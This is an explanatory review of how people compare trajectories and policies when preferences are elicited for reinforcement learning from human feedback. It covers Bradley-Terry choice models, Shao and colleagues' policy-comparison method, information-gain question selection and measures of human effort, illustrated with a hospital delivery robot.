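# How hard it is for people to compare policies and trajectories when their preferences are elicited

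## What people are asked to compare, and how the effort is measured

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they value. Health economists use it to estimate what services are worth to patients. AI engineers use it when they cannot write down what a system should aim for. They show a person two examples of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a scoring rule to many such answers. A learning program then looks for behaviour that scores well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists these comparisons among the most common kinds of feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also use this family of methods to fine-tune language models.

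How hard a comparison is depends on what the person has to look at. Suppose a hospital robot carries parcels between buildings. It can hurry and pass close to people, or keep its distance and arrive late. An engineer wants to know how the staff weigh speed against safety.

| Term | Meaning | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation | With a pedestrian within two metres, stop nine times in ten and otherwise slow down; and so on for every other situation |
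| Trajectory | One concrete run, a sequence of situations and actions | Tuesday's 10:15 delivery: down the ramp, across the courtyard, past a visitor at 30 centimetres, at the ward door after six minutes |
| Segment, or clip | A part of a trajectory | The two seconds around the visitor |
| Outcome summary | A short list of numbers saying how a policy scores on each objective | Seven minutes per delivery on average; 20 close passes per 100 deliveries |
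| Preference weights | Numbers saying how much a person cares about each objective | −1 for each minute, −4 for each close pass |
| Reward function | A rule that scores behaviour | Score = −(minutes) − 4 × (close passes) |

Staff can look at runs, clips and summaries. The engineer has to infer the weights and the reward function, which exist only in the staff's heads, if they exist at all. A policy is hard to show because it covers every situation the robot might ever meet, and nobody can watch all of them. A question about two policies therefore has to show something else, usually a few sample runs or an outcome summary, and both lose information. A handful of runs will rarely reveal a fault that occurs once in 500 deliveries, and a summary leaves out details such as the visitor being on crutches.

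Minutes and close passes are this robot's features, the measurable aspects of behaviour that the reward depends on. Researchers commonly assume the reward is linear in the features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) write the reward of a trajectory ξ as R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists each feature's total over the run and w lists the weights. Tuesday's delivery took six minutes and included one close pass, so it scores −6 − 4 = −10.

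### Why comparisons, and what they cost

The engineer could collect other kinds of feedback. Staff could demonstrate the task by controlling the robot themselves, or watch one run at a time and rate it out of ten.

Demonstrations need somebody who can do the task well. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, liken the person giving feedback to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Demonstrating can also be tiring. Merker and colleagues had 12 people compare simulated runs of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. They measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard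 questionnaire, and compared the scores with those of 12 other people who had corrected a robot by moving it with their hands. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for the hands-on corrections. With physical demand left out, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups of 12 are too small to show whether comparisons were also less demanding in other ways.

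The argument against numerical ratings is that a person who scores runs out of ten has to decide what a seven means and then apply that standard consistently. Comparisons avoid this, which is why Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, write that preference feedback "places low cognitive demands on the human". Similar claims are common in the field.

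There is good evidence that people can compare items more accurately than they can score them, though it comes from rather different material. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site, each with 100 people randomly assigned either to give every item a number or to compare items two at a time. When judging the areas of circles, people who compared were wrong 6% of the time, while the numbers put 18% of pairs in the wrong order. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. For advertising taglines, the rates were similar (29% and 31%), but "error" there meant only that people disagreed with one another, since no tagline is correct. The results suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

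The comparison group also finished sooner in all seven tasks, but it had fewer questions to answer because its version put the same items into pairs. If each of the ten taglines appeared in one pair, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a rating about 34. On the same assumption, comparisons were still faster for the city distances, at 10.5 seconds each against 19 for a rating.

People have to watch a robot's run, unlike a circle or a tagline, which stays still on the page. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing whole trajectories requires far fewer answers than judging single actions, but object that watching two of them could take more time or mental effort. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured something close to this in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty people spent 30 minutes comparing pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated moving figures and another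 30 minutes rating single clips. They produced 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and in questionnaires they described comparing as more demanding. For a running figure whose clips looked much alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shah's participants had to give a number, whereas White's sorted each clip into one of two classes, which is about as easy as a judgement can be. The unit of counting also matters. Each comparison involves two clips, so 8.7 comparisons cover 17.4 clips, and the comparisons were quicker per clip watched. The documentation for *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting feedback, is consistent with both findings. It says that comparisons are popular because they are simple, and that rating single clips can be less demanding.

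Comparisons can take a lot of effort when the material is long and there are many questions. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to compare 153 pairs of videos of a kitchen robot. When the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes, participants had each finished about 41 pairs, one every 44 seconds. A plain questionnaire about the same preferences took them about four minutes. Much of the burden came from asking about every possible pair. Participants in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) made 40 comparisons of vibration signals in under 13 minutes and reported a low workload. The people and tasks also differed, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of length, but it does show that effort can vary widely between tasks that are all called "comparison".

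Each answer also gives the engineer little information. A choice between two runs carries at most one bit, and as White and colleagues point out, it gives a person no way to say that both were bad. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the tension between rich and efficient feedback among the method's fundamental limits.

### The Bradley-Terry model

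To learn weights from choices, the engineer needs a choice model, an assumed link between a person's values and the probability of each answer. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model. For two options A and B it gives

$$P(\text{B over A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(B) - R(A))}}$$

Suppose Tuesday's delivery, A, has a score of −10, and a slower run, B, which took nine minutes and didn't come close to anyone, has a score of −9. The difference is 1, so the odds of choosing B are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. The probability would be 50% if the scores were equal and more than 99% if they differed by 5. Shah and colleagues divide the difference by a noise parameter, which is larger for people who answer more erratically; a value of 2 lowers the 73% to 62%. Thurstone's older model uses a normal curve instead of this logistic one, and Bewley and Lecue note that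 the two models often behave similarly.

The formula has no term for the length of the recordings or for what the person noticed. It gives the same 73% whenever two scores differ by 1, whether the recordings are clips or hour-long runs. Merker and colleagues represent attention by giving each feature its own multiplier, which drops to zero when the person ignores that feature. If a nurse looks away during the close pass, A scores −6 for her while B still scores −9, and the probability that she picks B falls to 5%. An engineer who fits the ordinary formula to her answer will conclude that she cares little about safety.

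### Inspection effort and trade-off difficulty

Inspection effort is the time and attention a person needs to find out what each option does. Trade-off difficulty is how hard it is to weigh the advantages against the disadvantages once the person knows this. If a nurse with good values makes an error because she missed two seconds of video, the problem is one of inspection effort.

The effort of watching and the effort of deciding can occur separately. Comparing two hour-long recordings takes a lot of watching but no deliberation if one ends with an obvious failure, such as the robot falling into a pond. The line "six minutes and one close pass, or nine minutes and none" takes a few seconds to read, but a conscientious person may take a long time to choose. Zhang and colleagues give a driving example in which one policy is better for comfort and another for speed; watching both cars again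 would not help anyone choose between them.

Bradley-Terry cannot separate the difficulty of weighing a trade-off from the effort of inspecting the runs. Tuesday's run and a ten-minute run with no close passes both score −10 because their large differences cancel, so the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. It predicts the same for Tuesday's run and a near-identical run on Wednesday, but there the person struggles to find any difference at all, as was probably the case with White's running figure. The two difficulties also need different remedies. Shorter clips and outcome summaries reduce inspection effort but leave the trade-off unchanged, or even sharpen it by putting the two numbers side by side. A study that reports "easier" questions may therefore have changed only one of these.

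### Measures of effort and error

Human-factors researchers define mental workload as the relation between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) sorts measures of workload into performance on a main or secondary task, questionnaires, and bodily signals such as heart rate and eye movements. Measuring bodily signals is invasive and hard to do outside a laboratory, and studies of preference questions mostly rely on measures that are easier to use.

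Response time is the easiest measure of effort to collect. With video, people need to watch the clips to the end before they can answer responsibly, so response time reflects inspection more than deliberation. A quick answer may come from an easy question or from a person who has given up, and a slow answer isn't necessarily careful. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants selected reward functions with or without a score for how well each one matched human preferences; six of them took longer without the score and still chose worse. Some researchers fix the time and count answers instead. Experts in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) worked in three-minute rounds and gave 86.7% more preferences when they could compare behaviours in groups, with error rates of 10.8% for groups and 12.8% for pairs. However, one judgement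 about a group can imply several pairwise preferences, so the number of preferences can exceed the number of decisions.

The NASA-TLX asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Just Like This* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which each item is a slider from 0 to 100 and the "raw" score is the mean of the six, while the original version weights them by how the person ranks their importance. People fill it in after a block of questions, so it cannot identify which question was hard. The mean can also mislead, as it nearly did in Merker's comparison with hands-on corrections, where most of the overall difference came from physical demand. Tiredness also carries over from one block to the next. One of Shankar's participants gave a high effort score to the supposedly easy method straight after the 30 minutes of video pairs.

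Many studies ask participants whether the questions were easy. This matters because people who find a task unpleasant stop doing it, but a question format that feels easier can be less accurate. In a user study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), participants found comparisons with an "About Equal" button slightly but consistently easier than a sliding scale for strength of preference, even though the sliding scale did better on the quantitative measures.

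How often people answer "equal" or "incomparable", or skip a question, is one measure of difficulty. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers commonly treat "equal" as a 50% chance for each option and drop pairs that people mark "incomparable". In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), participants could skip a question when they were unsure. A high rate of such answers suggests a problem, but an engineer can't tell from the rate whether people saw no difference, saw large differences that cancelled out, or wanted to finish. Skipping also removes the hardest pairs from the data, so the error rate on the remaining pairs is misleadingly low.

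A researcher can show the same pair twice and check whether the answers agree. Disagreement suggests noise, but the person may also have changed her mind for good reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research in which people construct preferences while they answer, and list practice, fatigue and earlier examples among the things that shift those preferences. Agreement doesn't show that the person considered everything relevant, since a porter who always picks the faster robot can be consistent without ever looking at the pedestrians.

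Measuring error against a known answer avoids that problem. Preferences, unlike the areas of circles, have no correct answer, so researchers assign one. Merker and colleagues told participants to want four things, including an upright mug and distance from the laptop, and then scored how well the learned reward picked out trajectories that met those goals. *CRED* (2026), which tests a method for generating questions, combines this kind of score with ratings of ease and the NASA-TLX, and such combinations are more informative than any single number. But participants with assigned goals are applying someone else's trade-off, so their mistakes show how well they read the trajectories and applied the instructions, and very little about how hard it would be to settle their own priorities.

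When people do answer from their own values, nobody can observe the correct reward to check the learned one against it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* therefore tested its learned rewards with another comparison, computing the best trajectory under each of two learned rewards and asking each participant which trajectory was better.

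## Learning a person's values from comparisons of whole policies

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ask people to compare whole policies rather than single runs or clips. They work out how few comparisons it takes to find the best policy for one person, and how to present the policies so that the person can compare them.

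In Shao and colleagues' setting, the engineer already knows the decision process, meaning how the world responds to each action and how each action scores on k objectives. For a route planner, they treat each intersection as a situation and each turn as an action. A policy's value is a list V of k numbers, its average total on each objective. The person has k hidden, nonnegative weights w and values the policy at w · V. If the values she gives two policies differ by more than a threshold ε, she prefers the one she values more. Otherwise she answers "indistinguishable". Unlike a person in the Bradley-Terry model, she never answers at random.

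Only the weights are unknown, and Shao and colleagues doubt that people can state them as numbers, such as 3 for scenery and 2 for traffic. Other researchers tested several formats in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021), where participants typed in weights, filled in Likert scales, compared the names of objectives in pairs, and compared the best routes for individual objectives. The route comparisons are close to the first step of Shao's method.

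### From answers to weights

In the hospital robot example, the engineer counts parcels delivered on time and pedestrians given plenty of room, because rewards in this model are never negative. Per hour, a fast policy scores 9 for parcels and 1 for pedestrians, and a careful policy scores 3 and 5. A nurse's hidden weights are 1 for a parcel and 3 for a pedestrian, so the fast policy is worth 12 to her and the careful one 18.

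The engineer first computes the best policy for each objective alone, then has the nurse compare these policies two at a time, keeping the winner each time, which takes k − 1 questions. Here the nurse picks the careful policy, which becomes the benchmark. The benchmark's value matters because the later steps measure everything against it. Shao and colleagues prove that, if ε is small enough, the benchmark is worth at least 1/(2k) of the best achievable value.

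Next the engineer needs a set of basis policies whose value lists are different enough to determine all the weights. The best policy for each objective may not be enough, since one list can be a combination of the others. So the engineer searches for policies that score as strongly as possible in directions the existing ones do not cover. Strong scores matter because if a basis policy differed from the benchmark only slightly in safety, the nurse would say "indistinguishable" and the engineer might conclude that safety had no weight. The engineer can do this search without asking anyone questions and can reuse the results for other staff.

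A comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much. To measure that, the engineer dilutes the better policy with a "do nothing" policy that is worth zero on every objective. (Shao and colleagues suggest that the same method could find somebody's ideal coffee, with water as the "do nothing" option.) The nurse compares the fast policy with a mixture in which the robot follows the careful policy with some probability and otherwise stays in its dock. The engineer adjusts the probability by binary search, halving the remaining range after each answer. With ε = 0.5 and a search that starts between 0 and 1, it goes like this:

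| Chance of the careful policy | Value of the mixture | Answer, given that the fast policy is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | Fast policy |
| 75% | 13.5 | Mixture |
| 62.5% | 11.25 | Fast policy |
| 68.75% | 12.375 | Indistinguishable |

The engineer concludes that the fast policy is worth about 0.6875 times as much as the careful one; the true ratio is 0.667. Writing p for the weight of a parcel and r for the weight of giving a pedestrian room, this gives

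$$9p + r = 0.6875\,(3p + 5r)$$

and therefore r ≈ 2.85p, against a true ratio of 3. With more objectives there is one such equation for each basis policy other than the benchmark. Fixing the overall scale supplies the last equation, and the scale has no effect on which policy is best. The engineer solves for the weights and computes the best policy for them.

### How the number of questions grows

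Shao and colleagues prove that the whole procedure needs

$$O\left(k \log \frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

comparisons. There are at most k − 1 ratios to estimate, and each search takes a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the precision. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, three objectives and a threshold of 0.01 would take about 25 questions. A threshold ten times finer would raise this to about 35, and six objectives at the original threshold would take about 55.

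These numbers are small, but the quality of the resulting policy is limited by how small a difference the person can detect. The guaranteed bound on the gap between that policy and the best one shrinks with the cube root of ε, so halving the bound requires an ε one eighth as large. Asking more questions can't make up for a coarse threshold, because ε is a property of the person.

The guarantee also weakens as objectives are added. In the main theorem, the bound on the gap contains a factor of (√k + 1)^(d + 14/3), where d is the number of independent directions among the policies' values. When d equals k, that factor is about 2,200 for three objectives and over 500,000 for six. A second version of the algorithm replaces it with k^(13/6), which is about 11 for three objectives and 49 for six, but this version requires a setting that depends on ε. The engineer can estimate ε by having the person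 compare the benchmark with slightly diluted copies of itself until they no longer notice a difference. Shao and colleagues have small k in mind, and they leave open whether the cube root can be improved.

### Why single runs can mislead

Showing the nurse one run from each policy, though simpler, may not reveal which policy is better on average. Shao and colleagues give the example of one policy that produces good and bad runs at random and another that always produces mediocre ones. Suppose the erratic policy's runs score 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. It is better on average than a steady policy that always scores 4 and worse than one that always scores 6, but its run wins half of the single-run comparisons in both cases. Bradley-Terry noise hardly helps, since the erratic run would then win 50.8% of the time in the first case and 49.2% in the second.

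The engineer therefore can't determine which policy a person prefers by counting wins between single runs. But if values are linear, each choice between two runs still rules out some combinations of weights, and enough varied pairs will narrow them down. An engineer who knows the decision process can then calculate each policy's average value without asking the person about policies.

The case for asking people to compare whole policies is stronger when they care about something an average leaves out, such as the risk of a very bad run, because comparing two certain outcomes can't show how someone feels about risk. But Shao's model assumes that people care only about averages, so it excludes the people for whom comparing policies would be most informative.

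### A policy in k + 1 runs

People can't inspect a full policy, so Shao and colleagues represent each one by a weighted trajectory set, which contains at most k + 1 runs, each with a probability. The weighted average of the runs on every objective exactly equals the policy's. The policy must be able to produce each run, so a car can't be in Manhattan one moment and New Orleans the next.

Such a set always exists because of Carathéodory's theorem, which states that if a point in k dimensions is a weighted average of some points, it is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. The proof removes points one at a time. With k + 2 or more points, there is always a way to shift weight among them without changing the average or the total, because there are at least k + 2 weights to adjust and only k + 1 conditions to satisfy. The shift continues until one weight reaches zero. That point is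 then dropped, and the process repeats until at most k + 1 points remain.

With travel time as the only objective, two runs are enough to match a policy's average. Suppose a driving policy takes 40 minutes half the time, 60 minutes 30% of the time and 100 minutes 20% of the time, for an average of 58. Moving probability to the 60-minute drive keeps the average at 58 if two thirds of it comes from the 40-minute drive and one third from the 100-minute drive. Moving 60 percentage points this way eliminates the 100-minute drive, leaving 40 minutes at 10% and 60 minutes at 90%. Moving 30 points in the opposite direction eliminates the 60-minute drive instead, leaving 40 minutes at 70% and 100 minutes at 30%.

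Doing this directly would be impractical for a long task, since the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with their length. Shao and colleagues instead build the runs one step at a time. At each step, they extend each partial run in every possible way, then compress the collection back to k + 1 partial runs.

A random sample of runs would be simpler to produce, but it could easily miss a rare crash. If crashes are one of the objectives, a weighted set must include it, because otherwise the average would be wrong. The person may then have to decide how much a crash with a weight of 0.2% matters. If her values are linear, a list of the k averages would contain the same information. Showing her runs is worth the extra effort when she can't tell what an average comfort score of 0.7 would feel like.

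### Missing the flight

Shao and colleagues illustrate the format with a trip to the airport. Driving takes 40 minutes with 90% probability and 180 minutes with 10% probability, because of accidents. The subway always takes 60. The drive averages

$$0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 180 = 54$$

minutes, so anyone who cares only about average time, and notices six minutes, should drive.

Now suppose the traveller's gate closes in 90 minutes. She has a one-in-ten chance of missing the flight if she drives and no chance if she takes the subway. If missing it is as bad for her as M extra minutes of travel, the drive is equivalent to 54 + 0.1M minutes of travel and the subway to 60, so she should take the subway whenever M is more than 60. Most people would accept far more than an extra hour of travel to avoid missing a flight. An engineer who models only travel time cannot explain her choice with any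 positive weight on minutes, and one who also includes scenery may attribute her choice to the view from the train.

The compression makes this worse. With the same 90-minute limit, the driving policy with three possible times misses the flight 20% of the time, but it never misses in one of its two-run summaries and misses 30% of the time in the other. A traveller who answers sensibly about what she sees could prefer the policy when shown one summary and reject it when shown the other.

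Adding missed flights as a second objective solves both problems, because the values are linear again and the weighted set has to reproduce the 20%. However, the engineer must think of missed flights before asking any questions, and each added objective can mean another run to inspect. A longer list of objectives won't always work either, since some people dislike uncertainty itself.

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, used simulated driving policies to test a consequence of linear values. If a mixture of policies is worth the average of its parts, someone who prefers policy C to policy E must also prefer C to any mixture of the two. In a first round, 50 people compared five policies, and C ranked first and E second. In a second round, 66% of 41 people preferred a mixture of mostly E (65%) and C (31%) to C alone (one-sided p = 0.03),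 but 71% preferred C to a more even mixture of all five policies.

This is suggestive evidence against linearity, but testing two mixtures raised the odds of finding an effect by chance. The car also picked a new policy every 18 steps, on courses of up to 80 steps, so people saw a blend of driving styles within one trip and may simply have liked the blend. The airport drive is a gamble on the whole trip, and people could react to that very differently.

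### What the method asks of people

With three objectives, each policy can need four runs, so a single question can involve eight. With six objectives, it can involve 14. The number of questions also rises, so total viewing grows roughly with the square of the number of objectives. By the earlier rough counts, three objectives would require up to 200 runs and six up to 770. Shankar's participants took about 22 seconds per video, and at that pace the viewing would take up to about 73 minutes for three objectives and nearly five hours for six.

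Despite this, the threshold ε in the model does not depend on the number of objectives. A constant threshold seems unlikely for a person who has to remember eight runs and weight each by its probability. If ε doubled between three and six objectives, the bound in the second version of the algorithm would rise by 26% on top of the increase from k. The questions about ratios also involve lotteries in which the robot may not turn up at all, and lotteries are themselves hard to compare.

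The algorithm assumes error-free answers, so one mistake can make its estimate wrong. If the nurse mistakenly picks the mixture on the first question in the table, the engineer discards every probability above 50%, including the right one. Her later answers, even if accurate, push the estimate back towards 50%, which would imply that she values a pedestrian's space at five parcels instead of three. The search would never reach the "indistinguishable" answer that ends it. Asking each question several times would help but would take more viewing time.

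### Comparing groups of runs

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler way of showing several runs at once. A simulated robot searched houses for objects, with five objectives such as speed, exploration and safety. People compared two groups of runs, each produced with its own weights on those objectives. The researchers inferred weights from these comparisons and measured how closely they matched weights chosen by experts, with 1 as a perfect match.

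| Format | Answers | Runs watched | Match with experts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 |

For the same amount of viewing, groups needed fewer answers and gave much better weights. The contrast probably exaggerates the benefit of grouping, because Hwang and colleagues also fitted the group answers differently, using each one to eliminate a region of possible weights. Fifty single pairs also did worse than guessing equal weights without asking anyone. In the sample answers, experts often put 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others, and equal weights would score 0.71 against that. The gap was smaller when people judged whether the resulting behaviour suited the intended situation, with win rates of 65% for groups of two and 55% for single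 pairs.

Comparing groups of runs doesn't necessarily solve the problem of the erratic policy either. In their theoretical analysis, Hwang and colleagues pair runs from the two groups and count a group as preferred if it wins clearly more than half of the pairings. The erratic policy wins half of its pairings against the steady one, so neither group counts as preferred, whichever policy is better on average. People looking at a whole group might notice the size of the wins and losses, but the model doesn't account for that.

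### Avoiding the trade-off, or reporting it

Two papers from 2026 change the question that people answer. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward from each of several teachers with conflicting aims, so no teacher has to compromise with the others. In its test with human feedback, one teacher favoured fast running and another favoured calm, low-effort movement. Each judged 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes. The teachers were the researchers, so the test shows that the method can work but not how hard it would be for anyone else. The method produces a set of policies with different compromises, and each user must pick one. Users therefore still have to compare whole policies, which is the comparison that Shao and colleagues set out to make answerable.

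In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person prefer either run, call the two equivalent, or call them incomparable because each is better in some way. In Shao's model, a person who prefers neither option can only answer "indistinguishable", which the engineer takes to mean that the two are nearly equal. If the nurse gives that answer to the first question in the table because she is torn, the search stops at 50%, which again gives a value of five parcels for a pedestrian's space.

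Drago's model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The scores for the two preferences depend on the sum of the differences across objectives, as in Bradley-Terry. The score for "incomparable" rises as those differences conflict more. With plausible settings, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 64% for Tuesday's delivery and the ten-minute run, whose four-point differences cancel out. For two identical runs, it gives "equivalent" a probability of 71%.

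Some behavioural evidence supports the extra answer. Drago and colleagues cite experiments by Tversky and Shafir in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and work by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. Drago and colleagues' own results are theorems and a simulation in a small grid world, so they don't show whether people can reliably tell "equivalent" from "incomparable" while watching a robot.

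The extra answer also makes the learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that any model meeting their basic requirements for the four answers has a non-convex fitting problem, so standard methods can settle on a fit that isn't the best. Drago's engineer also has to learn the objectives, whereas Shao's knows them and lacks only the weights. With two objectives, the engineer can recover them from the answers up to a scaling of the conflict between them, but can't tell which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers equally well.

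## Choosing questions by information gained and effort required

An engineer with a simulator can generate thousands of pairs of runs, but hospital staff may have time for only 30 questions, so the engineer has to choose which pairs to show them. Most methods for choosing keep a probability for each candidate set of weights. After each answer, they use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that made the answer likely and lower the rest. Planning the best series of questions would take too much computing, so the engineer picks the best next question after each answer. The criterion used to pick the best question largely determines how hard the questions are to answer.

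### Volume removal

One popular measure of information gained in robotics is volume removal. Suppose the engineer starts with 1,000 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability of 0.1%. After an answer, the engineer multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way. The probabilities now add up to less than 100%, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. By this measure, the best question has the largest expected shortfall.

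Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that two identical options maximise this quantity. Let p be the probability that the person picks the first option, averaged over the candidates. That answer occurs with probability p and removes 1 − p. The other answer occurs with probability 1 − p and removes p. The expected volume removed is therefore

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

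which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. Two copies of Tuesday's delivery achieve this, because every candidate predicts a coin flip. But the answer halves every candidate's probability alike, so when the engineer scales the total back up to 1, nothing has changed. With K options the maximum is 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one run achieve it.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser usually stopping at some other local peak before it finds the useless question, though it can still stop close to that question. In their example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally plausible. Splitting that range in half produces a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart.

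### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose questions by information gain, which relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a question has two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 when one answer is certain. Information gain is the amount by which an answer q should reduce the entropy of the weights w, on average:

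$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q[H(w \mid q)]$$

By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the probability of w by P(q | w) / P(q). Taking the logarithm of that ratio and averaging it over all weights and answers gives the same quantity in another form:

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w)]$$

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable her answer would be even if the system knew her weights.

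Suppose the engineer knows that the nurse gives each minute a weight of −1, and thinks the weight of a close pass is equally likely to be −2 or −4. Tuesday's delivery took six minutes with one close pass, and the slower run took nine minutes with none. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the nurse picks the slower run 73% of the time if a close pass has a weight of −4 and 27% if it has a weight of −2.

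| Question | System's uncertainty | Person's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Tuesday's delivery | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Tuesday's delivery or the slower run | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Five deliveries like Tuesday's or five slower ones | 1 bit | 0.06 bits | 0.94 bits |
| A decisive question, which the two candidate weights answer in opposite ways with certainty | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

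All four questions remove the same expected volume, one half, because the average prediction is 50% each time. Information gain separates them.

Choosing one question at a time is relatively efficient. Bıyık and colleagues guarantee that it collects 90% of the information in the best possible series with at most about 2.3 times as many questions. In four simulated tasks, with 100 random sets of weights in each, choosing questions by information gain also led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. The simulated users made fewer mistakes on the information-gain questions, particularly early on. But they made only slightly fewer than on random questions, so much of the difference between the two methods comes from how hard the volume-removal questions were.

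### The user study

Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants judged simulated runs of a car and of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Each participant first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question.

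After each question, participants rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and reported whether they could tell the options apart. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They reported more often that they could not tell the options apart with volume removal, and this difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot.

At the end, participants compared two new trajectories, each the best under the weights one of the methods had learned. They preferred the information-gain trajectory for both the car and the tossing robot (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this test because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long.

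This is good evidence that people find questions easier when a method avoids near-identical pairs. It doesn't show that choosing pairs by information gain makes questions easier when people can already tell the options apart, and no participant answered random questions for comparison. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* estimates that information-based questions were 1.95 times as likely as random ones to lead to the better-rated trajectory. That result is borderline (p ≈ 0.05), and it concerns what the system learned rather than how easy the questions were.

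### When to stop asking

Each question takes somebody's time, and later questions tend to reveal less. Bıyık and colleagues assign every question a penalty in bits and subtract it from the information gain. The engineer asks the question with the largest difference and stops when that difference is negative. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the engineer would ask the nurse about five deliveries (gaining 0.94 bits) but not about one (gaining 0.16 bits).

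They prove that this is the best time to stop. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so on average a question provides no more information later than it would now. If the best available question isn't worth the effort of answering it, a longer series of questions isn't either. The proof assumes that the effort per question does not fall over time. If a nurse gets faster with practice, later questions might become worthwhile, and the rule would then end the questioning too early.

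It is harder to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the nurse's time. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty for asking a question so that questioning would end roughly when the learned weights stopped improving. This avoids redundant questions, but the penalty doesn't measure anybody's effort.

### Information per second

Bits per question is a poor measure when some questions take much longer than others. If the nurse watches every delivery in full, the single-delivery question takes 15 minutes and the five-delivery question takes 75. They yield 0.64 and 0.75 bits per hour, so the five-delivery question's advantage is almost sixfold per question but only 18% per hour.

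Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, choose questions by this kind of rate, dividing the expected information by the expected time to answer:

$$R = \frac{\text{expected information in bits}}{\text{expected seconds}}$$

Their system learns whether words have a positive or negative connotation. It can ask a person to label one word, to select the most positive or most negative of several words and label it, or to rank several words and mark where the positive ones end. Labeling one word has two possible answers, so it gives at most 1 bit. Selecting from four words has eight possible answers, or at most 3 bits, and ranking four words has 120, or at most 6.9 bits.

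| Question | Number needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes |
| Select from four words | 468 | about 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 191 | about 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest questions, but selection takes the least time, though only by four minutes. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimate that ranking has the higher information rate at every list length and that, of the lengths they considered, ten words gives ranking its highest rate. Those estimates count bits about the whole classifier, whereas the table measures the time to reach a particular accuracy. For selection, the estimated rate peaks at three words. Choosing from ten words reduces the error faster per question than choosing from three, but more slowly per minute.

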